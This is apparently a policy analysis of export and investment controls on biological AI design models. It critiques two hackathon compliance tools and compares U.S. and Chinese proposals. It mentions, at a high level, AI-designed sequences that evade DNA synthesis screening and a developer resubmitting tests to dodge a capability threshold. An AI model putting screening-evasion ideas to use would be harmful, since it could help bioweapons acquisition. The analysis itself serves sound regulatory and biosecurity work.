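In Durrani's worked example, a user wants to send China a model for "autonomous sequence optimization for immune evasion". The tool assigns the model to ECCN 4E091. Its output lists a mandatory licence with a presumption of denial, and a section 744.6 restriction on any U.S. person who helps integrate or fine-tune the model.

The example does not include the amount of training compute, which decided whether a model matched 4E091. Elsewhere in the paper, Durrani writes that low-compute models with high biological uplift "may fall outside this specific control", and a specialised immune-evasion model is probably one of them. The correct classification depends on the virus. A model of AAV capsids would be EAR99. A model trained on unpublished data about a listed virus might fall under 1E001 and so require a licence for export to China, and one built around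 a military agent could fall under the ITAR. If the weights were public, the EAR would not cover them. Section 744.6 would restrict the person helping only if that person knew of a link to weapons or military intelligence.

Durrani then ran three tests. For the "Weights" test, she entered a biological design model with 70 billion parameters, and the tool reported that the January 2025 rule required a licence to send the weights to China. The tool should have asked for more information, because a parameter count alone cannot establish whether the rule required a licence. Training such a model on 9.3 trillion tokens, the number used for Evo 2, would have taken about 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 4% of the rule's threshold. She also did not specify whether the weights were closed.

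The "Service" test concerned a U.S. citizen who provides code for a Chinese cloud laboratory, and the tool applied the section 744.6 restriction. Durrani is right that exporters who think only about shipments can miss this rule. But nothing in the scenario suggests a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Her separate checklist for users includes a question about what they know about the partner, and the test should have included it too.

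The citizen's program also needed a classification. If the cloud laboratory has a DNA synthesizer covered by 2B352.j, and the program both designs genes and builds them on it, the program could match 2D352. The tool could therefore overstate one control and miss another in the same transaction.

In the "Evasion" test, a model designed "decoy" sequences to get past DNA order screening. The tool flagged General Prohibition 10 and treated the intent to avoid screening as a criminal violation. But that prohibition depends on an export violation, and getting past a DNA supplier's screening is not in itself an export violation.

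Some people who design such sequences are trying to improve the screening. Zakaria describes how Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated protein sequences could pass DNA suppliers' screening tools, which led to better detection methods. Giving that project a red card would have treated it as a crime. It is better to ask whether any sequence codes for a listed toxin, which could make the file 1E001 technology, and whether the exporter knows of a weapons purpose.

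Durrani's cross-check of the tool also suggested that weights might fall under General Prohibition 10 even without a specific ECCN. This is correct only if a violation is connected with the weights.

### Its use of 2E001, section 744.6 and outdated rules

Durrani names only two ECCNs in her text, 2E001 and 4E091. She uses 2E001 as an example both of a code that a biological capability can lead to and of a capability that produces a red card. But a capability such as pathogen design cannot match 2E001 unless the information concerns a listed machine or program. For most pathogen and toxin technology, she needed 1E001.

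Her definition of a U.S. person is also too narrow. The EAR's definition includes anyone physically in the United States, but an appendix to the paper lists citizens, permanent residents and U.S. entities, with a note that being in the country does not by itself make somebody a U.S. person under section 744.6. Under her definition, the Boston laboratory would wrongly leave its Chinese employee out of its section 744.6 checks.

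Two of the rules she relied on were no longer operating normally in April 2026. Executive Order 14110 had been revoked 15 months earlier, but she describes it as still setting a reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Manlangit and colleagues noted the revocation in a paper for the same hackathon, so the information was available.

ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations, so citing it was not wrong in itself, but a status card for April 2026 should have mentioned that BIS was not enforcing it. The entry is now gone. A current tool would need section 744.24, the new control on data centres that National Law Review describes, though that section would not apply to a protein model sent as a file.

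Durrani acknowledges that static mappings go out of date and says the tool needs a "last updated" label. She also lists these limits:

- It cannot replace legal review of intent and knowledge.
- It cannot detect unpublished is-informed letters.
- Users must check the latest screening list themselves.
- It does not fully automate deemed exports.
- It does not cover the ITAR.
- It cannot screen individual DNA sequences.

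These limits are real, but they do not account for the errors in her tests. Most of those errors come from matching a capability to a rule before establishing the facts the rule depends on.

### Why agreement among language models is weak evidence

Durrani checked the mapping by looking for consensus among Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and she reports that this found some gaps. Consensus cannot show that the mapping is correct, because the models may have learned from the same articles and repeat the same mistakes. For example, many law-firm summaries from January 2025 describe 4E091 as a new requirement, and a model that relies on them could miss the later decision not to enforce it.

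Suppose three models each misclassify 10% of items. All three will be wrong on the same item about once in 1,000 items if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they always make the same errors, in which case the second and third models add nothing. You can't tell which situation applies from how often the models agree. After the consensus check, the paper still contained the mistaken definition of a U.S. person and the revoked executive order.

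Official decisions provide a better test because they do not depend on the person who built the table. They include BIS's classifications, its advisory opinions and the explanations it publishes with its rules. Neosaxitoxin is a good test case because BIS gave different answers at different times. A correct table returns EAR99 for January 2023 and 1C351 for 23 December 2024. A research cell sorter with 26 detectors should move from 3A999 to 3A069 on 16 January 2025. These cases test whether a table handles names, numbers and dates correctly, but not how it treats the weights of a biological model. To test that, a laboratory could submit its own model to BIS and add the answer to the test set.

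Expert classifiers can cover cases without an official answer if they work independently. Two people should receive the same factual record, without the table's result or each other's reasoning, and write down the words of the entry that they think the item matches. If they disagree, the laboratory needs to either improve the row's description or ask BIS about it. Manlangit and colleagues also said that a formal rating of how well existing rules cover a type of tool would need validation by legal experts, which they had not done.

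Most biological AI items are probably EAR99, so overall accuracy can be misleading. If 17 of 20 test items are EAR99, a table that always returns "EAR99" is right 85% of the time but misses all three controlled items. A laboratory should therefore count missed controls and false alarms separately. It should also include test items that omit an essential fact, such as the name of the virus, where the correct response is to ask for the missing fact.

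### Testing a language model as a classifier

IAPS tested whether one language model, Claude Opus 4.8, could classify items itself. The researchers gave it example questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations, but no other support. They studied the answers qualitatively and did not report an accuracy rate, so the test does not show how often the model would be right.

The model did several things that a classifier needs to do. It combined an entry on the Commerce Control List with definitions from another part of the EAR and converted units correctly. It also identified an Nvidia Vera Rubin board from a picture alone, and recognised a controlled ASML lithography machine even though the researchers had mistyped its name.

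These results are encouraging for hardware, which has model numbers and data sheets. They are a weaker guide to protein models, whose descriptions rarely contain parameters that a classifier can match to a threshold.

IAPS recommends a more realistic benchmark whose inputs include manufacturers' data sheets, letters about end use and plenty of irrelevant detail, as real applications do. The items should be varied and unusual, since staff already know how to classify common ones. The benchmark should compare models from several companies and at several levels of capability. IAPS also wants BIS to run a pilot programme to measure accuracy and identify the most common errors.

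A laboratory can use a language model to look for entries it may have missed, but a person has to read each entry the model suggests. The laboratory should keep a dated copy of the rules the model used, so a reviewer can tell whether an error came from the model's reasoning or from outdated rules.

### Why keyword searches miss technology entries

Searching the regulations for an organism's name can miss relevant entries, though it seems safer than asking a language model. *Biosecurity Export Control Navigator* (Golding, 2026) describes another tool from the same hackathon, which puts export control lists from the United States, the European Union and Australia side by side. It contains 3,384 entries, of which 637 are American, 2,652 European and 95 Australian. A search finds an entry only if the search term appears, letter for letter, in the entry's title, list of items or related controls.

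A search for "chikungunya" can therefore find 1C351, which names the virus. It will not find 1E001, which covers technology for the virus but identifies items mainly by their ECCNs. Someone who relies only on the search would find the control on the culture but miss the control on an unpublished method for growing it. A search for "protein design" would not lead to 2E001 either, even if the protein were an enzyme for a listed synthesizer.

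The misses that Golding reports are in the European data. The EU spreadsheet gives only codes and short titles, so Golding added the full text for 73 of the 93 main codes in Category 1. The other 20 include every software and technology entry in that category, because those entries refer briefly to a general note and list no items. Across the whole EU list, 2,579 entries can be found only through their titles. The American data are much fuller, with item text for 92% of entries, but full text does not help if the entry doesn't contain the organism's name.

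To fix this, the laboratory can build a second index that links each item to the entries that refer to its ECCN. The links lead from a virus listed in 1C351 to 1E001 and 1E351, and from a synthesizer listed in 2B352.j to 2D352, 2E001, 2E002 and 2E301.

The links also help with updates. Golding suggests reloading the lists regularly and comparing versions to detect changes. Comparing versions would have shown that neosaxitoxin was added to 1C351, but not that the addition affected 1E001, whose wording did not need to change. When an entry changes, the laboratory should review every row linked to it.

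Comparing official sources can reveal other problems. Golding found that the EU's spreadsheet gives animal pathogens a separate code, 1C352, while the consolidated regulation places them under 1C351. Of the 637 American codes, 301 have no EU counterpart at the same level. So if the German hospital later sends something outside the EU, it cannot simply copy the Boston laboratory's ECCNs into its records.

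Golding built the tool alone over three days, did not test it with export control specialists, and describes it as a navigation aid. Both hackathon authors considered whether someone could use such a tool to find weak points in the rules. Durrani treated this as the main misuse risk, while Golding thought the tool would help only a little, because anyone can compare the public rules for one ECCN by hand within an hour. A laboratory that publishes its table should state that "no match" is not permission to export.

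### A checklist of errors

Before relying on a row, the reviewer can look for four kinds of error.

| Error | How it shows | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The row requires a licence but does not identify the listed agent, machine or threshold that the item matches | A model with 70 billion parameters assigned to 4E091 without a token count | Write down the matching words of the entry and the fact that satisfies each one |
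| Missed control | The row shows "no match" but does not record the organism, the linked technology entries or the recipient checks | A search that finds chikungunya virus in 1C351 but not its production method in 1E001 | Follow the links from each listed item, then check the recipient and end use |
| Stale entry | The row has no date, or its code or paragraph is missing from the text in force on the transfer date | A reporting threshold from Executive Order 14110 applied in April 2026 | Compare the row with the regulations and enforcement notices for that date |
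| Wrong item | One code covers the whole tool, or the entry concerns a different kind of thing from the file | A pathogen-design model assigned to 2E001, which covers technology for Category 2 equipment and software | Classify each file separately and name the item that its information helps to develop, produce or use |

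## Control entries written around biological function

A laboratory with an error-free mapping table could still have no ECCN for a harmful organism built from unlisted genes. Only a government can fill that gap, by writing an entry that describes what an agent or tool does. In October 2026, the United States and China each published a proposal that partly takes this approach. Neither would create an ECCN, because the U.S. Treasury's proposal concerns investment and China's would amend its own export control catalogue.

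### Four ways to write an entry

Regulators can define a controlled biological item or model by its name, by a measurement, by its function, or by listing particular models.

| Basis of the entry | What an exporter can verify | What it catches | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named agents, as in 1C351 | Which organism or toxin the item concerns | Known agents and modified versions of them | New agents are missing until somebody adds them |
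| Measured parameters, as in 3A069 | A figure on a data sheet or in training records | Everything past the figure, including harmless items | Technology moves past the figure |
| Biological function, as in part of 1C353 | A test result or an expert's judgement | New agents and tools, once somebody recognises what they can do | The wording lasts, but the tests need replacing |
| Individual models | The model's name and version | The listed models, and perhaps modified copies | Each new release needs a decision |

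The June 2026 letters to Anthropic show how the last option works. Commerce named two models, so the requirement's scope was clear, and it withdrew the requirement 18 days later. A permanent list would be harder to maintain because other researchers could fine-tune and rename a listed protein model, and BIS would have to decide when the result stopped being the same model.

Parameters can become outdated quickly too. The Treasury's current investment rules took effect in January 2025. According to Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026), they prohibit certain investments in Chinese companies whose models are trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computational operations. ESM3 is just above that threshold, and the capsid model is at 6% of it. Less than two years later, the Treasury proposed dropping its computation thresholds. National Law Review's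 *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* explains that the Treasury now thinks no single measure separates advanced models from others, because developers also improve models with synthetic data and new post-training methods.

### The Treasury's proposed definition

The Treasury published its proposal on 26 October 2026, at 91 Fed. Reg. 67396, to implement the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act of December 2025. The proposal would prohibit U.S. persons from making certain investments in companies that work on a "prohibited technology" and have specified ties to China or another country of concern. National Law Review summarises the biotechnology part of that definition. It begins with developing, engineering or using a biological system, or a component of one, "to modify, enhance, produce, or control" any of the following:

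- certain export-controlled agents or toxins, and "novel agents and toxins capable of similar effects"
- energetic materials, such as explosives, and the substances used to make them
- new or high-performance functional materials, such as self-repairing coatings
- pharmaceutical compounds and their delivery systems
- biofuels

The definition also covers developing or producing certain equipment, laboratory automation, and "certain computational or bioinformatics tools". Legal 500's *Implementing COINS* (2026) lists the purposes of these tools as research design, optimisation, modelling and simulation, discovery, and assessment of biological systems or processes. Nearly every biological design tool does at least one of these. "Certain" implies that some tools are excluded, and investors would need to know which ones.

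The Treasury set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for comments. The proposal has no legal effect until the Treasury issues a final rule, which the COINS Act requires by 13 March 2027, so the current rules, Part 850, stay in force for now. Law firms disagree about whether the new rules, Part 851, would replace Part 850, as National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) expects, or operate alongside it, as National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) expects.

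### What "similar effects" would add

The clause on novel agents addresses the gap Sandbrink identified in lists of names. A newly designed protein that poisons cells as ricin does could fall under the clause, even if the two sequences have little in common. An organism built only from unlisted genes could too, if it caused a disease like one that a listed pathogen causes. The clause still depends on the list, because the new agent has to be compared with a controlled one. If an agent caused an entirely new kind of harm, there might be no controlled agent to compare it with.

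The phrase "similar effects" comes from the summary, so an investor should check the Federal Register text before relying on the exact wording. As summarised, the clause doesn't specify which effects count. Two toxins might block the same nerve signal but have lethal doses that differ a thousandfold. A virus might spread as easily as a listed one but cause only a mild cold. The word "capable" also leaves open whether a computer prediction is enough or somebody has to make the agent and test it.

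It is also unclear whether the clause covers design on a computer at all. A company that trains a model to propose new toxins, but never makes any, isn't obviously using a biological system. Its model would fit better under the language on computational tools, which doesn't depend on harmful effects. MichBio, Michigan's biosciences trade association, reports in *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions* that the Treasury has asked for comments on how to define biological systems.

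Vague wording causes fewer problems in an investment rule than in an export control entry. An investor examines one company before a deal and can ask what it does without classifying each of its files. Investment notifications are also far fewer than export licences. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the current programme's first 21 months, whereas BIS approved about 1,000 licence applications in 2021 just for biological items going to Australia Group members. However, notifications are only part of the checking that investors do.

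Getting an answer from the Treasury could be harder than getting one from BIS. An exporter can ask BIS to classify a model before finding a customer, but a party could ask the Treasury for non-binding feedback only on an actual prospective deal whose main terms were already in a binding document.

### The capsid model under the Treasury wording

The Boston laboratory's planned transfers would not become investments just because they involve biotechnology. Holland & Knight reports that a Treasury official said the proposal doesn't cover licensing agreements between U.S. and Chinese pharmaceutical companies. That changes if the laboratory forms a joint venture or buys shares.

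| Arrangement | Likely result under the proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to the Chinese institute for research | Not covered | No investment or joint venture |
| Joint venture with the institute to develop capsids | Prohibited if it meets the rule's tests for a joint venture and for the partner | A capsid delivers a gene therapy |
| Buying shares in a private Chinese company that designs capsids | Prohibited | Same reason; the company's design tools may also match |
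| Joint venture with the German hospital | Probably not covered | The hospital would need a specified tie to a country of concern |
| Employing the Chinese national in Boston | Not covered | Employment is not an investment |

The employee would count as a U.S. person under the proposal, as they do under section 744.6 of the EAR. If the employee bought a stake in a friend's gene-therapy company in Shanghai, the purchase could be prohibited. The exception for deals below $50,000 doesn't apply to prohibited technologies.

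None of these results depends on the clause on novel agents. AAV is not known to cause disease, so a capsid that avoids antibodies doesn't have effects similar to a listed pathogen's in any ordinary sense. The project matches because it makes a medicine, so an investor could be barred from funding work whose weights and sequences are EAR99 for export.

The Treasury acknowledges that its restrictions could harm public health. It has asked whether to limit the pharmaceutical category to frontier technologies and whether its equipment categories need tighter boundaries. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's U.S. trade association, accepts the security concern but warns against making the restrictions too broad. BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals* quotes the organization's chief executive, John Crowley: "We cannot restrict our way to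 success."

### China's proposal separates platforms from products

In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, including 23 in AI and five in biopharmaceuticals. China would prohibit the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Comments were due on 15 November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), exporters have had to register the listed technologies before export since the announcement, even though the catalogue changes are only proposed.

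Some of the biopharmaceutical entries concern a "technology process platform" for cell and gene therapy or for siRNA, short pieces of RNA that can switch off genes. The proposal describes such a platform as reusable technology that was developed through sustained research and can support several lines of products. It would prohibit transferring ownership of a proprietary platform abroad. It would not prohibit transferring the technology needed for one particular drug, or licensing the platform if ownership stayed in China.

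China's platform entries would restrict the general method and leave the product-specific information uncontrolled, which is almost the reverse of the EAR's "required" test. This approach suits a government that wants to keep a valuable industry at home, but it is a poor model for biosecurity, where the dangerous item may be a single product.

Another of China's proposed entries does concern dangerous biology. It would prohibit exports of technology for specified genetic modification of pathogens and for "directed gain-of-function passages". Passaging means growing a pathogen repeatedly in cells or animals so that it adapts, and gain of function means giving it a new or stronger ability. The exceptions for licensing and for individual products don't apply to this entry.

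This entry describes an activity and doesn't require a weapons purpose. If the virus and method are among those specified, it could therefore cover technology for a civilian project to make an influenza virus spread more easily, which section 744.4 of the EAR leaves out. It is less clear whether a model that predicts useful mutations would count as technology for modifying the virus.

The AI entries rely mainly on measurements. China would require a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

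- training computation of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on specified public evaluations at the time of export

The ranking test adjusts automatically as models improve. But a developer could negotiate a sale while its model ranked eleventh and need a licence by the delivery date because a rival had dropped out. A ranking also measures only relative ability, so if every model became more dangerous, the eleventh would still fall outside this test. The capsid model has 10 billion parameters, which is 0.5% of the number in the second test.

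If the Chinese institute later improved the capsid model and licensed it back to Boston, the licence would probably fall outside the platform prohibition, though the institute might have to register the licence first. Selling the improved model outright could fall within the prohibition, because one capsid-design model can support many therapies. Greenberg Traurig lists viral vectors among the technologies that companies would have to check against the specific entries.

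### BIS, the Australia Group and Congress

BIS gave a functional reason for its January 2025 controls on laboratory instruments, but it wrote ECCN 3A069 around the instruments rather than the uses that concerned it. BioProcess International's *Department of Commerce cracks down on biotechnology exports* quotes a warning about training AI for military uses, including human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials and possibly biological weapons. The Treasury's 2026 proposal also mentions brain-computer interfaces and new materials.

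The Australia Group also tends to control things that exporters can name. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) implemented the group's decision to add neosaxitoxin by writing it into the EAR. The group has accepted functional wording at least once, when it agreed in 2021 to control synthesizer software "capable of" designing and building genetic elements. That wording applied only to software for a listed machine, so exporters could first check whether the machine was listed. An entry for AI models would need to be tied to something similarly definite, and the group could adopt it only if no member objected.

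Congress has concentrated on companies and deals, and none of the measures described here sets a test for what a biological model can do. In May 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, asked the Treasury to add biotechnology to its investment rules, mentioning drug discovery platforms among other concerns. The Biotech Investment National Security Act, introduced in the House in June (H.R. 9102) and in the Senate in August (S. 5316), would put biotechnology into the statute. It would also let the Treasury review pharmaceutical licensing deals with certain Chinese companies, which the Treasury's own proposal does not cover. The BIOSECURE Act, passed in December 2025, restricts federal purchasing and grants involving designated biotechnology companies, as Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* explains.

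### The procedure for emerging technologies

BIS could use an existing procedure for such a test. Under Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, government agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and the public can comment. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread.

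BIS then has to require a licence at least for countries under a U.S. embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China. The State Department proposes the control to the relevant international group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, the U.S. government decides whether to keep the control on its own.

BIS used this procedure for the synthesizer software and for four marine toxins. It proposed unilateral controls on the toxins in May 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Control List*, 2022). It asked whether the controls were clear, what U.S. producers could already do, how the controls would affect those producers, and whether the controls would slow the toxins' spread abroad (JD Supra, 2022). The toxins joined the list about eight months later, and the synthesizer software took about eleven months.

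Those times are acceptable for a toxin, which does not change, but long for a list of individual AI models, since most of the frontier tools in the Global Risk Index were less than 18 months old. A functional entry would not need rewriting for each release. But BIS would have to explain how it could slow the spread of tools that come from many countries and are often free to download.

### The case for following function

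The scientific case for functional wording is strong, because proteins can keep their biological function despite large changes in sequence. Chan and colleagues describe enzymes designed by the AI model ProGen that worked about as well as natural enzymes, although some shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones. ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein that was only 58% identical to the closest known one. A rule based on sequence similarity could miss a toxin redesigned to the same extent.

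Chan and colleagues recommend concentrating on abilities associated with large-scale harm, such as increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or its resistance to treatment. An entry could name those abilities instead of covering every tool that can design something new, which would leave ordinary protein design uncontrolled.

Researchers have used the Evo AI models to design complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the phages worked. But no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. A functional entry would therefore be a precaution, and regulators would have to decide how strong a prediction of danger must be to justify a license requirement.

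### The cost of testing capability

An exporter can look up a virus's name in minutes, but would need specialists, a test and a threshold to find out whether a model can make a virus more transmissible. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that many of these tools come from academic laboratories and start-ups with far fewer resources than large technology companies. It also found no agreed definition of a design tool "of concern". U.S. policy on dangerous research offered one possible starting point because it described experiments by their results, such as changing which hosts a pathogen can infect, but that policy was disputed.

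Similar models can also be classified differently depending on the test used. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. An entry based on that test might control the model, while one based on the randomised laboratory study of novices, who showed no significant improvement, might not. Critics argue that such trials understate the risk because practical experience matters less than people assume. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing these results directly.

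A pass mark would let some models escape control by chance. Suppose an entry controls any model that answers at least half of a 100-question test correctly. A model that would get 52% right in the long run would fall below the mark about 31% of the time, if the questions are independent. With 1,000 questions, it would still fall below the mark about 10% of the time. A developer could repeat the test and submit the lowest score unless the entry fixed the number of attempts.

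The testing itself could need an export licence. Bloomfield and colleagues are concerned about evaluations that contain controlled information, and this problem would become more serious if every developer had to run such an evaluation to classify its model. A laboratory with Chinese staff might need a deemed-export licence for the test report before it knew whether the model needed a licence.

Supporters of functional controls can answer many of these objections with a standard evaluation. A government institute could keep the questions secure and publish the test's version, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the margin around the pass mark. Small laboratories could submit their models instead of hiring virologists. BIS had a precedent in 4E091, which let exporters rely on technical opinions from government experts. But the result would apply only to the version tested,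 and a recipient could later train a model such as Evo 2 on the viruses its developers left out of the training data.

### Medicine and open science

A functional entry could also cover medical work, because drug developers often want the same abilities that worry biosecurity researchers. Chan and colleagues describe a model, ProteinDPO, that produced more stable versions of a surface protein from H5N1 influenza. Vaccine designers stabilise viral proteins in this way, but an entry on "optimising pathogen proteins" would cover the model. An entry on "immune evasion" would cover the Boston laboratory's capsid designer.

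Exemptions can reduce this burden if they are specific. China's proposal releases technology for individual drugs, and the Treasury proposal includes a national-interest exemption in which public health is a factor, although National Law Review expects it to be largely unavailable in practice. For an export entry, BIS could exempt approved vaccine projects and safety tests, or models trained only on data from unlisted organisms. An exemption for anything with a "medical purpose" would be too easy to claim, since a weapons programme could describe its work that way.

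Open models are harder to control because a new ECCN would not apply to published weights, and most of the Global Risk Index's Red tools are fully open. Moulange and colleagues note that the EAR's exclusion for published software has exceptions for some encryption software and for software used to produce firearms. BIS could write a similar exception for dangerous biological models. Later releases would then require a licence, but copies already downloaded would remain available, and other scientists would lose the chance to check and build on the work.

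Managed access is a middle course in which a developer keeps the weights, checks who its users are and lets them run the model through a website. Moulange and colleagues list it among their seven most promising measures. China's proposal would similarly exempt foreign access to its restricted large models from the licensing rules when it is through a website or programming interface. Managed access protects the weights and lets the developer stop a suspicious user, but scientists cannot inspect the model as fully. It also leaves open the legal question from the Anthropic case, since BIS might still treat some of the model's answers as exports.

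### Control at DNA synthesis

Regulators could instead act when somebody tries to turn a design into DNA. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because a sequence has to become a molecule before it can do harm, whichever model designed it. A supplier can examine the order without estimating everything a model might do. This approach would in practice cover open models too, because their users need DNA.

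Screening based on sequence similarity can miss redesigned toxins, so a supplier still has to recognise function. Benchtop synthesizers let users avoid suppliers, and some toxins, including conotoxins, can be made without DNA.

Screening also does little to stop a government that has its own DNA synthesizers. Moulange and colleagues expected well-resourced and technically competent actors, such as state weapons programmes, to be the first to misuse design tools. Export controls on models, machines and expert help would still matter for those actors. Screening is more useful against individuals and small groups who have to buy their DNA.

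Any functional entry BIS writes for models would be easier to apply if a factual question about training data came before the capability test. The entry could cover only models trained on unpublished data about a listed pathogen, and require a licence only if a standard test showed a specified harmful ability. This would exclude the capsid model without a test. It would also exclude a model trained entirely on public data about dangerous viruses, even though that model might score as highly as one the entry covers. BIS could close that gap by including public data, but then many general protein models would need testing, including the Boston laboratory's.
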